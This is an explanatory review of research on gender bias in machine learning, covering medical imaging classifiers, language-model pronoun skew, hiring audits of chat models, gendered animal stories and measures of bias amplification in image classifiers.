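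To test whether scarcity causes such gaps, researchers have to change the share of women in the training data and keep everything else the same. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) did this with chest X-rays. Its main dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases, and 56.5% of the images were of men.

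They trained models on sets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% women, and tested each model on women and men separately. Each disease appeared equally often in the women's and men's images, so a difference in disease rates could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data and checked the results with three kinds of neural network and a second X-ray dataset, CheXpert.

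Models trained only on images of men had a lower AUC on women than models trained only on images of women, and the reverse held for men. When one sex made up only 25% of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than with equal numbers. But models trained on equal numbers of each sex did about as well on either sex as models trained on that sex alone.

Larrazabal and colleagues show the drop in charts and significance tests but give no overall figure. Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, describe it as not large. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute it to anatomical differences visible in the images, so the test images differ somewhat from the training images when a model is trained on one sex and tested on the other.

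### Later work on chest X-rays

Ceccon and colleagues used the same NIH images for the experiment described earlier, in which removing every woman widened the true positive rate gap from 1 percentage point to 6. The gap did not grow steadily as women became scarcer. It was 4 points after they removed a fifth of the women and 3 points after they removed four fifths. The increases to 4 and 6 points were statistically significant.

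Removing four fifths of the women from the census data had even less effect. It left women as fewer than one in ten of the records but widened the gap by only 1 point. The gap grew sharply only when no women remained. The study covered seven datasets, and in the comparisons by race, age, skin type and marital status, scarcity never widened the gap significantly. The marital-status gap even shrank, from 36 points to 29, when the disadvantaged group was absent.

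Wrong labels generally did more damage than scarcity. *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a short version of the study by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, recommends putting the effort into well-labelled records for testing models on disadvantaged groups.

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues found no clear effect of sex on models that detect COVID-19. They varied the share of men among 700 COVID-19 patients from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and kept the 700 comparison images half male and half female. Mean accuracy stayed between 97% and 99% in all three versions of the task. This is limited evidence because the accuracy figures combine both sexes, which could hide poor accuracy for one of them. In a test set with 10% women, a model could be right about every man and only 70% of the women and still score 97%. The COVID-19 images also came from a different collection than the comparison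 images, so the models may have partly learned to recognise the collection instead of the disease.

Two recent studies disagree about whether ordinary X-ray models favour men. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found better performance for men in all three datasets it examined. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 models and used resampling to check whether each gap was larger than chance would produce. They found no significant sex difference in AUC in four of five datasets, including two of the three in the 2025 study. In the fifth, PadChest, 8 of 54 models showed a significant difference. Seven of those eight detected an enlarged heart, and their AUC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women.

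False positive rates, however, differed significantly between the sexes in 93 of 117 models at one hospital and 55 of 117 at another. In the NIH images, none of the 54 models showed a difference. Each model used one threshold for everybody, and the two hospitals' results resemble the cut-off example, where the model ranks patients equally well within each sex but a shared threshold produces different error rates for women and men. Lotfinia and colleagues did not vary the share of women in the training data, though, and their tests could easily have missed a difference in AUC smaller than about 0.035.

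### Balancing small clinical datasets

Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, tried balancing the numbers of women and men in two heart datasets. One, used to predict deaths, had 299 heart-failure patients, 105 of them women. The other was larger and covered coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. They used SMOTE, which makes artificial patients by blending the records of real ones. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, both with and without sex as a feature.

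The table shows women's false negative rate minus men's, in percentage points. A positive figure means that the model missed more cases among women.

| Dataset | Sex as a feature | Original mix | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Yes | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Heart failure | No | 3.8 | 13.9 |
| Coronary disease | Yes | 11.7 | −7.7 |
| Coronary disease | No | 12.5 | −10.5 |

For heart failure, balancing made the models worse for both sexes. When sex was included as a feature, the share of deaths they failed to predict rose from 36% to 85% among women and from 28% to 67% among men. Accuracy fell from 84% to 76%, not much better than the 68% a model would get by predicting that every patient survives.

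For coronary disease, balancing cut the share of ill women whom the models missed from 25% to 5%, while the share of ill men missed hardly changed, from 13% to 12%. The models then missed a larger share of ill men than of ill women. Overall accuracy rose from 86% to 88%.

Including sex as a feature did not close the gap in either dataset, although it does in the cut-off example. In the heart-failure data, the gap was smaller when sex was left out, perhaps because there were too few women to learn from. Only 34 women in that dataset died, so a typical test set would have included about ten of them, and one more missed death would have raised the women's false negative rate by 10 points. The significance tests also treat 100 random splits of the same patients as separate evidence, which makes the gaps look more certain than they are. Straw and colleagues point out that artificial patients add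 no new information and only shift the model's focus.

Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, got equally mixed results for liver disease. They tested four kinds of classifier on a dataset of 441 men and 142 women. Balancing reduced the gap in missed cases from 21 points to 13 for random forests but increased it from 24 to 29 for logistic regression. It made almost no difference to the third classifier, and for the fourth it turned a 3-point gap against women into a 5-point gap against men.

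All four classifiers became 3 to 4 points more accurate overall. However, Straw and Wu appear to have drawn their test patients from the enlarged dataset, so some of the patients the models classified correctly may have been artificial.

Adding women to the training data does not always improve results for women in other kinds of images either. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) found that its models tended to favour men when trained on both sexes, whatever the percentage of women. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of medical images in which performance on women stayed the same, or sometimes fell, as women's share of the training data rose.

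### Equal numbers with unequal disease rates

Balancing the liver data also strengthened the association between sex and disease. In the original records, 65% of the women and 73% of the men were ill. Most of the artificial women were healthy, so after balancing the figures were 31% and 54%. The gap grew from about 9 points to 23, so the models could learn a stronger link between being a woman and being healthy.

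Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, separated this problem from scarcity. They used scans of calf muscle to detect peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs. The scans came from photoacoustic tomography, a technique that sends light into the body and records the sound that results. Every training set had 24 women and 24 men, and 24 ill and 24 healthy people. Only the division of the ill between the sexes changed:

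| Training set | Ill women | Healthy women | Ill men | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal disease rates | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Men ill twice as often | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Men ill five times as often | 4 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Only men ill | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

In the most extreme set, a model could get every answer right by recognising the patient's sex and ignoring the disease. Relying on an easy clue is called shortcut learning. Models trained on that set scored 0.21 lower on AUC when men and women in the test set had equal disease rates, while models trained on equal rates performed consistently on every test set. As the training sets became more skewed, the models also tended to miss more disease in women relative to men.

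The scans do contain information about a person's sex. A separate model could tell women from men with an AUC of 0.75, nearly as well as another model could detect the disease (0.79). When Knopp and colleagues kept the disease model's internal features and retrained only its last layer to recognise sex, it reached an AUC of 0.74. The study had only 147 people, and the margins of error are wide. The AUC for recognising sex, for example, could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.94.

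Ill women were scarce in this experiment's training data, although women overall never were. A hospital would miss this problem if it counted only women and men, so it also needs to count how many of each sex are ill and how many are healthy.

### When scarcity produces an accuracy gap

Having few women in the training data lowers a model's accuracy on women when two conditions are met. Patterns in men's records must apply poorly to women, and the model must be unable to correct for this, either because it applies one rule to both sexes or because it has too few women's records to learn a better rule for them.

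Alloula and colleagues measured how good a guide one group is to another. Inside a neural network, each image becomes a list of numbers, called its representation, from which the last layer works out the answer. They compared women's and men's representations among people with the same true label, using total variation distance. This is 0 if the two groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. They then proved a limit on how much the mix of training data can matter when two models share the same representations:

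change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2 × distance + change in overall accuracy

If the distance is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 1 point, neither sex's accuracy can change by more than 5 points. In the cut-off example, a third of ill women have markers between 40 and 60, where there are no ill men, so the distance is 1/3 and the limit allows a large change in accuracy. If women also became ill at 60, the distance would be 0, and a model trained only on men would work just as well for women.

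To test the idea, Alloula and colleagues trained models on 11 mixes of each pair of groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of records constant. The distance between two groups predicted how much the mix mattered. Three common explanations did not reliably predict this: a group's scarcity in the original training data, the model's initial accuracy on the group, and an uneven split between positive and negative labels.

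In two large radiology models, the distance between images of women and men was smaller than the distance between types of X-ray view. As expected, balancing the training data by gender had little effect, while balancing it by view or procedure raised average accuracy by about 3 points. Because the results rest on correlations and an upper limit, a large distance suggests that scarcity may matter but does not prove that it will.

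Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, built a mathematical model in which they could vary each cause of a gap separately. Each person is a point in one of two overlapping clouds, one for each group, and each group has its own rule for assigning labels:

label = sign(weights · features + offset)

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived formulas for the accuracy on each group of a simple classifier trained on the combined data without group labels. The formulas apply when the dataset and the number of features are both very large. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but the formulas matched their simulations.

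As in the cut-off example, the gap was large when the groups had different rules and one group was much smaller. A gap could also appear when the rules were identical, if group membership correlated with the label. This effect was stronger when there was little data.

The classifier was equally accurate on groups of equal size only if the groups were alike in other ways. If one group's features varied more, the classifier did worse on that group, which had to make up more than half the data for accuracy to be equal. If a group's members were very similar, the classifier could be more accurate on that group than on the majority, even with only 10% of the data coming from it.

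Training a separate model for each group can raise or lower accuracy. When the rules were similar for both groups, splitting the data tended to reduce accuracy for the smaller group, because its model could no longer learn from the larger group's data. In Straw and colleagues' results, the effect depended on the disease. Training on women alone, with artificial patients added, lowered accuracy for women with heart failure from 83% to 80%, but raised it from 85% to 91% in the coronary data.

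Scarcity matters less when a model can adjust for sex directly. In *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling*, Elleaume, Hebling Vieira and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate the normal size of brain regions for a person's age and sex. They used training samples with up to ten times as many women as men, or the reverse. These extreme ratios raised the error in people's scores by less than 0.1 standard deviations, although the scarcer sex tended to have larger errors. Samples with too many younger people raised the error by about 1 standard deviation. This is probably because adjusting for sex requires only enough women and men to estimate the difference between them, while adjusting for age requires people across the whole age range.

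## Replication: how language models reproduce gender patterns from text

A language model picks up gender patterns even if nobody has recorded anyone's gender, because "he" and "she" are among the words it learns to predict. Suppose "the nurse said that" appears 100 times in the training text, followed by "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times. Each time, the training procedure charges a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gives "she" a probability of s and "he" the rest, then:

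average penalty = −0.8 × ln(s) − 0.2 × ln(1 − s)

Suppose the training text uses "he" 80% of the time and "she" 20% of the time in a given context, and the model gives "he" a probability of s. The model's average prediction penalty (cross-entropy loss) is 0.69 when s is 0.5, 0.50 when s is 0.8, and 0.64 when s is 0.95. The penalty is lowest when s is 0.8, the same as the share in the text, so training to reduce it moves the model towards the text's skew.

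A model's output can be more skewed than its training text even when its probabilities match the text exactly, because the output also depends on how the model chooses each word. Suppose the text calls 80% of nurses "she". A model that picks words at random according to their probabilities will do the same, while one that always picks the most likely word will call every nurse "she". A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at a temperature of 0.5 the figure would be 94%.

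The model uses the same weights for all phrases rather than keeping a separate count for each, so what it learns about "nurse" also affects words that occur in similar contexts. It may lean towards "she" for "phlebotomist" after seeing the word only a few times, because the surrounding words are about patients and clinics. Sharing weights can also blur the differences between words and leave a general lean towards one gender.

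### From word embeddings to chat models

Early research on these associations concentrated on word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) showed that embeddings completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They tried to fix this by removing the part of each gender-neutral word's embedding that pointed towards one gender. Caliskan and colleagues (2017) then introduced the embedding association test described earlier. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and a 2019 critique by Gonen and Goldberg, who found that stereotyped words still clustered together after the correction. For example, "nurse" might no longer be close to "she" but still be close to "receptionist".

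Early word embeddings gave each word a single list of numbers. BERT, which Google released in 2018, calculates a new list each time a word appears, based on the words around it. BERT learns by filling in blanks and chat models learn by predicting the next word, but both get their associations from their training text.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether BERT's associations between gender and profession come from its training text. They continued its training on sentences balanced by swapping the gendered words, then measured how unevenly it filled blanks near the names of professions. The bias score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08. In a larger version of BERT, the score for "male" and "female" fell from 1.82 to 0.10. This is good evidence that the text produces the associations, at least in small models and for this kind of blank.

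### Do models simply copy their data?

A model can copy the overall lean of its training text without copying the differences between words, or the reverse. A simple formula separates the two:

ln(odds of "she" in the output) = a + b × ln(odds of "she" in the text)

A model that copies the text exactly has a = 0 and b = 1. Suppose "she" makes up 80% of the pronouns for nurses in the text and 10% of those for mechanics. A model with a = ln 2 and b = 0.5 would use "she" for 80% of nurses and 40% of mechanics. It uses "she" more than the text does overall, but still more often for nurses than for mechanics. If b were 0, the model would use "she" equally often for every job.

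Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, compared models' choices with their training data word by word. They studied systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. English speakers can say "I have become a student" without revealing their gender, but an Italian translation needs either the feminine "diventata" or the masculine "diventato". The systems were older and trained on a single public dataset, so the researchers could count how often each form appeared in it. On average, the masculine form accounted for 68 to 71% of the uses of a word.

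The table shows what the more accurate system, a Transformer, did with words that referred to the speaker.

| Language | Masculine form more common in training data: feminine chosen | Masculine chosen | Feminine form more common in training data: feminine chosen | Masculine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 173 (44%) | 221 | 24 (52%) | 22 |
| French | 130 (41%) | 187 | 22 (58%) | 16 |
| Italian | 140 (42%) | 192 | 12 (48%) | 13 |

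The system chose feminine forms only slightly more often in the second group than in the first, and the second group is small. If it had always used each word's more common form, it would never have chosen a feminine form in the first group or a masculine form in the second.

This does not rule out copying, because the system also receives the speaker's voice, and a good translation should follow the speaker instead of the word counts. Conti and colleagues therefore replaced the information from the audio with zeros to measure the system's bias from language alone. Its average probability for the masculine form was 74 to 81%, higher than the masculine share of the training data, so it amplified the skew. A second type of system, the Conformer, gave 63 to 64%, slightly below the masculine share of the data.

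The Conformers nevertheless chose the right form for only 39 to 50% of the feminine words, compared with 77 to 81% for the Transformer, because they made less use of the voice. The Transformer was right for 91 to 94% of the masculine words, and its masculine choices depended less on the audio. Hiding up to a fifth of the most influential sound features reversed 52 to 67% of its feminine choices but only 19 to 25% of its masculine ones, which shows that the masculine form is the default unless the voice indicates otherwise.

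### Audits of models that screen job applicants

Hiring audits usually give a model the same résumé under a woman's name and a man's. Most recent audits of chat models have found that they prefer the résumé with the woman's name, although models that copied the bias toward men in most text about work should prefer the man's.

The audits gave models different tasks. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models score résumés one at a time. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) had them choose between two candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked for a yes or no on whether to call each applicant. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked separately whether to hire applicants and what to pay them. *Who Gets the Callback?*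 (2025) had models choose between equally qualified women and men for job ads in India. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) used embedding models, which rank résumés by similarity to a job description instead of writing answers.

| Audit | Models | Size | Result by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | 5 chat models | about 361,000 résumés | All five scored women higher, GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.45 points out of 100 |
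| Rozado | 22 chat models | 30,690 choices | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 chat models | 48,048 pairs per model | Ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points; one favoured men, by 1.92; two showed no gap |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | 7 chat models | about 180,000 or more queries per model | Women 14.46% more likely to be hired, but most models offered them less pay |
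| *Who Gets the Callback?* | 6 open chat models | 332,044 job ads | Women chosen between 1.39% and 87.33% of the time, depending on the model |
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | over 550 résumés, 120 names | Women's names favoured in 11% of comparisons |

The figures for An and colleagues come from VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), and the number of Indian job ads comes from *Are open source hiring bots biased toward men*. The 11% that the University of Washington (2024) reported for the embedding models is the share of comparisons in which the models favoured women's names, not the share of women they selected.

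Making a model choose between two candidates can turn a tiny preference into a large gap. When Rozado had the same models rate the résumés separately from 1 to 10, women scored higher by only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model showed a significant difference. If a model's underlying ratings were 8.04 and 8.00, both would round to 8, but a forced choice would go to the higher-rated candidate every time. When neutral labels replaced the names and each label stood for women and men equally often, the models chose both genders equally, which confirms that the names had caused the preference.

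The order of the candidates can matter more than their gender. The models Rozado tested chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, so he presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Ministral chose women 1.39% of the time when "Mr." and "Ms." appeared in one order and 99.86% when they were reversed. The average is 51%, which suggests little gender preference. Averaged the same way, Gemma chose women 93% of the time, Llama-3 86%, Granite 70% and Llama-3.1 41%. Qwen chose women 17% of the time in the original order.

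The Register's headline, *Open source AI models favor men for hiring, study finds* (2025), is too simple, because three of the five models with results for both orders favoured women. The article also reports that most of the models recommended equally qualified women for lower-paid jobs, so a model can choose women more than half the time and still steer them away from the best-paid work.

Gao and colleagues see a change between generations of models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, their only model from 2023, was the only one that favoured men. But An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women, and the 2023-era models tested by Gerszberg and colleagues tended to prefer hiring women. Differences in test design may explain the conflict. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 91% of applicants in the yes-or-no test, so gender could affect only the weakest cases, while a 100-point score can show small differences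 among strong applicants. The two audits may also have used different versions of the model.

A model can respond to names even when its average gender gap is zero. In Gao and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave different answers to the man and the woman in 3,759 of 48,048 otherwise identical pairs, or 7.8%. The differences almost cancelled out, with 1,873 favouring the man and 1,886 the woman. Some may reflect the particular names rather than gender.

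Scores also varied by race. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. VoxDev estimates that, with a pass mark of 80, these differences would raise the chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points for Black women and 1.4 for white women, and lower it by 1.4 for Black men. An audit that compared only women with men would miss the penalty for Black men.

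Other audits mostly found small or mixed differences. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes a test in which 11 models rated women slightly higher, even after researchers changed the instructions. In *FAIRE* (2025), which gender scored higher depended on the model and the field. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found some gaps of more than two standard deviations, but warns that such figures can be misleading when a model gives nearly the same score every time. If the standard deviation within each group is only half a point, a one-point difference on a 100-point scale is two standard deviations.

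### Missing female characters in animal stories

Stories about animals test what a model does when nothing in the prompt indicates a gender. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story in which a talking animal says, "I must go to the river," or to a farm, kitchen or store. They generated 23,800 stories about seven animals and identified the pronouns that referred to the animal in each. For comparison, they used 1,327 continuations of the river story by readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine.

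The last column of the table leaves out animals without a stated gender.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
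| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Across all the stories, 513 animals were female and 9,673 were male. More than half of the female animals were cats. Finkley and colleagues calculate that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but this figure compares the models' stories in all four settings with the people's river stories. In the models' river stories alone, 2.8% of the animals were female, which makes the difference nearly fivefold.

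The models' stories skewed more toward male characters than human writers' stories did, but this comparison does not show whether the models amplified the skew in their training data. Published children's books are less skewed than the models' stories. Nield (2026), in *'Virtually Absent': AI Models Practically Erase Female Characters From Kids' Stories*, cites an analysis of 300 popular books in which male animals appeared twice as often as female ones.

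The results only partly support Finkley and colleagues' argument that models avoid gender to reduce bias and end up erasing female characters. In the river stories, the models left 89% of cats and 99% of birds without a gender, far more than people did, which removed many chances for a female character. But OLMo 3 avoided gender most often and had the female share closest to the human one, while GPT-5.1 avoided it least and had one of the lowest female shares. Avoiding gender and defaulting to "he" seem to be separate tendencies, and a model can have either or both.

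### Younger women and older men

Guilbeault and colleagues, whose comparison of online images with the census appeared earlier, also found that language models link women with youth. They measured how strongly GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, associated 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", with women or men and with young or old people. The more strongly the model associated a category with women, the more strongly it tended to associate it with youth (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other language models showed similar patterns. Women and men in the US workforce do not differ clearly in age, so the models appear to have learned a distortion in online text.

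The researchers then used ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) in June 2024 to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, with 16 women's names and 16 men's. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. Hiring audits that keep the résumé constant cannot detect this difference, because it arises when the model writes the résumé.

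When ChatGPT scored these résumés from 1 to 100, it gave the highest scores to older men. Each additional year of age added about 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. But young women scored higher than young men. This may help explain why the study's results differ from those of the hiring audits, at least the one by Gao and colleagues, which used entry-level jobs and so was unlikely to reveal a preference for older men.

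People can pick up the same association from search results. In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, 459 Americans searched for pictures on Google. Some looked for people in particular occupations, and the others for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. In the first group, those who chose a picture of a woman then estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.5 years lower than those who chose a picture of a man did. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so their existing beliefs may account for some of this difference. People who saw no pictures of occupations also gave lower ages for jobs they thought of as female, but the gap was wider among those who did see them.

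### What training after pretraining changes

After pretraining a chat model on large amounts of text, developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and usually reward it for answers that people or other models prefer. This post-training changes the probabilities the model learned from the text. For example, if raters prefer answers that do not assume a gender, the model becomes less likely to write "he" or "she" about an unnamed doctor.

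Post-training is a plausible reason for the preference for women in hiring, but none of these audits tested the same model before and after it. Rozado leaves the cause open. Gao and colleagues argue that post-training first reversed the old preference for men and later brought models closer to neutral. Among OpenAI's models, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. The pretraining text could also contribute. In the web images described earlier, captions of men were more often negative than captions of women, so a model could learn to describe women more favourably from such text alone.

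Stereotypes can remain even when the overall preference reverses. The models in Rozado's study favoured women in all 70 professions, though not significantly for carpenters. They chose women more often in professions that employ more women in the United States, with a correlation of 0.48. In the earlier formula, the overall lean (a) favoured women, but the differences between jobs (b) partly followed the workforce.

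Pay offers can follow a different pattern from hiring. Most of the models tested by Gerszberg and colleagues offered women less than men with the same résumé, although they rated women as better qualified. GPT-4 and Gemini were exceptions. Across all industries, the pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar, but it reached 11 cents for one model in consulting. Telling the models to treat candidates fairly or explain their reasons did not consistently reduce the bias.

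Fine-tuning data can add its own skew, like the mostly male occupations in the OLMo 3 data described earlier. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that each stage of training can amplify, preserve or reduce a bias, and that the preferences of the people who rate answers can introduce new ones. They cite evidence that bias from pretraining persists through fine-tuning. Finkley and colleagues cite research in which models mentioned women more often but still described women and men differently.

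Progress on one task also may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gender gap in the hiring audit. But GPT-5.1, which is from the same company and a few months older, made 65% of its animal characters male, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. A developer that tested only hiring decisions would have missed the change in stories. To find out which stage of training caused it, researchers would need to give the same prompts to versions of one model saved before and after each stage.

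## Amplification: when a classifier is more skewed than its training data

A classifier amplifies gender bias when its answers link a gender to a role, object or outcome more strongly than its training data does. Classifiers assign labels from a fixed list, such as "cooking" and "driving", so researchers can count a model's answers in the same way as the labels in its training data. The comparison works only if the test pictures have the same mix of people and activities as the training pictures. If women make up a larger share of the cooks in the test pictures, a model can label more of the cooks as women and still be correct.

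### The 2017 finding

Zhao and colleagues trained a model on imSitu to name the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Women were 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures but 84% in the model's answers. The model scored the activity and the person together, so it could learn that "cooking" tends to go with "woman" and use one to help guess the other. For each activity, they gave each gender a bias score equal to its share of the role, as described earlier.

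They then took the gender with more than half the training pictures for each activity, and averaged the change in its score:

mean amplification = sum of (score in predictions − score in training data) / number of activities

Three activities show how this works:

| Activity | Majority gender | Share in training data | Share in predictions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Women | 67% | 84% | +0.17 |
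| Serving | Women | 59.8% | 87.8% | +0.28 |
| Tuning | Men | 87.8% | 100% | +0.12 |

These three verbs are among the most striking cases, with a mean amplification of 0.19. The mean across all 212 verbs was 0.050, or 5 percentage points. Only 46% of the verbs became more skewed, but their increases were large enough to make the overall mean positive. Amplification was stronger where the data was already lopsided, with a mean of 0.072 for verbs in which one gender accounted for over 70% of the pictures.

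The results for COCO, the set of everyday photographs, were similar. Mean amplification over 66 kinds of object was 0.036, and about two thirds of the objects became more skewed. For objects that appeared with one gender over 70% of the time, the mean was 0.081.

### Correcting the totals

Zhao and colleagues also tried to remove the amplification without retraining the model. Their method, a corpus-level constraint, limits the model's predictions across a whole collection of pictures. For each activity, men's share of the predicted people must stay within 5 percentage points of their share in the training data. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training data, so their share of the predicted cooks had to be between 28% and 38%.

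The program first finds the best answer for each picture separately and checks the totals. If too few of the cooks are men, it subtracts a small penalty from the score for "woman" in every cooking picture, then finds the best answers again. It repeats this up to 100 times, raising the penalty while the total is still outside the limits. Mathematicians call this technique Lagrangian relaxation. Because the penalty is the same for every cooking picture, the answers that change are those where the model only slightly preferred "woman", whether or not those answers were wrong.

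| Results on the test pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activities: mean amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| Activities: limits broken | 149 | 102 |
| Activities: recognition score | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| Objects: mean amplification | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Objects: limits broken | 38 | 16 |
| Objects: recognition score | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The method removed 40.5% of the amplification for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. It did not always reach its target. For example, it raised men's share of the cooks from 16% to 20%, still well below the lower limit of 28%.

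The constraint also needs a large batch of pictures, because a single picture has no gender ratio to correct. It is designed only to bring the predictions back to the skew of the training data, so even if it had worked perfectly, the classifier would still have labeled about two thirds of the cooks as women.

### Three faults in the 2017 measure

Wang and Russakovsky accepted the idea of amplification but found three faults in the formula.

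The amplification score is based only on the gender with the larger share, so equally serious errors can get very different scores. Suppose a set of pictures shows 50 women and 50 men, and 40 of the women and 10 of the men are painting, so women are 80% of the painters. One model labels every woman correctly but labels none of the men as painting, which raises women's share to 100% and gives a score of 0.20. Another labels every man correctly but labels all 50 women as painting. Women are then 50 of 60 painters, or 83%, and the score is only 0.03. Each model made ten mistakes, all of which strengthened the link between women and painting.

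The formula can also pick the wrong gender when one is more common overall, as with the ovens in COCO. Suppose 30 of 90 men and 20 of 30 women are painting. Men are 60% of the painters, although a woman is twice as likely as a man to be painting. A model that predicts every woman is painting and no man is makes the link between women and painting as strong as possible. But because men's share of the painters falls from 60% to zero, the formula gives −0.6, which would be read as a large reduction in bias.

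The third fault is that the formula doesn't separate two kinds of mistake. Men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards in COCO and 83% in the model's predictions. The model might have predicted keyboards that weren't there in pictures of men, or labelled women at keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky checked for both. The model predicted keyboards in 0.20% of the pictures of men, fewer than the 0.32% that had one. When a keyboard was present, however, it predicted "man" 78% of the time instead of 70%. The main problem was how the model recognised gender, so improving its recognition of keyboards would not have fixed it.

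### Measuring each direction separately

Their replacement, directional bias amplification, gives two scores. One measures how gender affects the prediction of a task, which here means any activity or object the model has to recognise. The other measures how the task affects the prediction of gender. For each pair of a gender and a task, the changes are:

gender to task = P(model predicts the task, given the gender) − P(task, given the gender)

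task to gender = P(model predicts the gender, given the task) − P(gender, given the task)

An increase counts as amplification if the gender and the task appear together more often than they would by chance, and a decrease counts if they appear together less often. The score is the average over all pairs.

Wang and Russakovsky use a set of 80 pictures in which 30 women are painting and 10 are not, while 10 men are painting and 30 are not. Suppose a model is right about all the men but says that 90% of the women are painting:

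| | Pictures | Really painting | Predicted to be painting | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 30 (75%) | 36 (90%) | 0.15 |
| Men | 40 | 10 (25%) | 10 (25%) | 0 |

The gender-to-task score is (0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.075. A model that labeled only 60% of the women as painting would score −0.075, because it would have weakened the link. The two models can still be equally accurate. If the first model's only errors among the women are the six extra it labeled as painting, and the second's are six painters it missed, both classify 85% of the women correctly.

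The change for each gender depends only on the balance between two kinds of error:

predicted rate − true rate = (false positives − false negatives) / number of people of that gender

For the women above, this is (6 − 0)/40 = 0.15. Because the two kinds of error offset each other, a model can be inaccurate without amplifying anything. If it missed six women who were painting and wrongly flagged six who were not, it would be right about only 70% of the women, but its score would be zero. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for English learners, uses the same kind of breakdown to explain amplification between groups.

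Amplification scores also vary when researchers retrain the same model from a different random start. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of neural network five times each to judge whether celebrities in photographs looked young or had big noses. The networks kept the same ranking for precision, but their amplification scores overlapped too much to rank. A small difference in score between two models, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one amplifies more. Wang and Russakovsky also checked 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 gave no margin of error for their fairness results.

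### What one threshold changed

The COCO model labeled 75.6% of the pictures "man", although only 71.2% showed one. Wang and Russakovsky used pictures held back for tuning to adjust the threshold for predicting "man" so that the two shares matched. Mean amplification on the test pictures, calculated with the original 2017 formula, fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The corpus-level constraint had lowered it only to 0.021.

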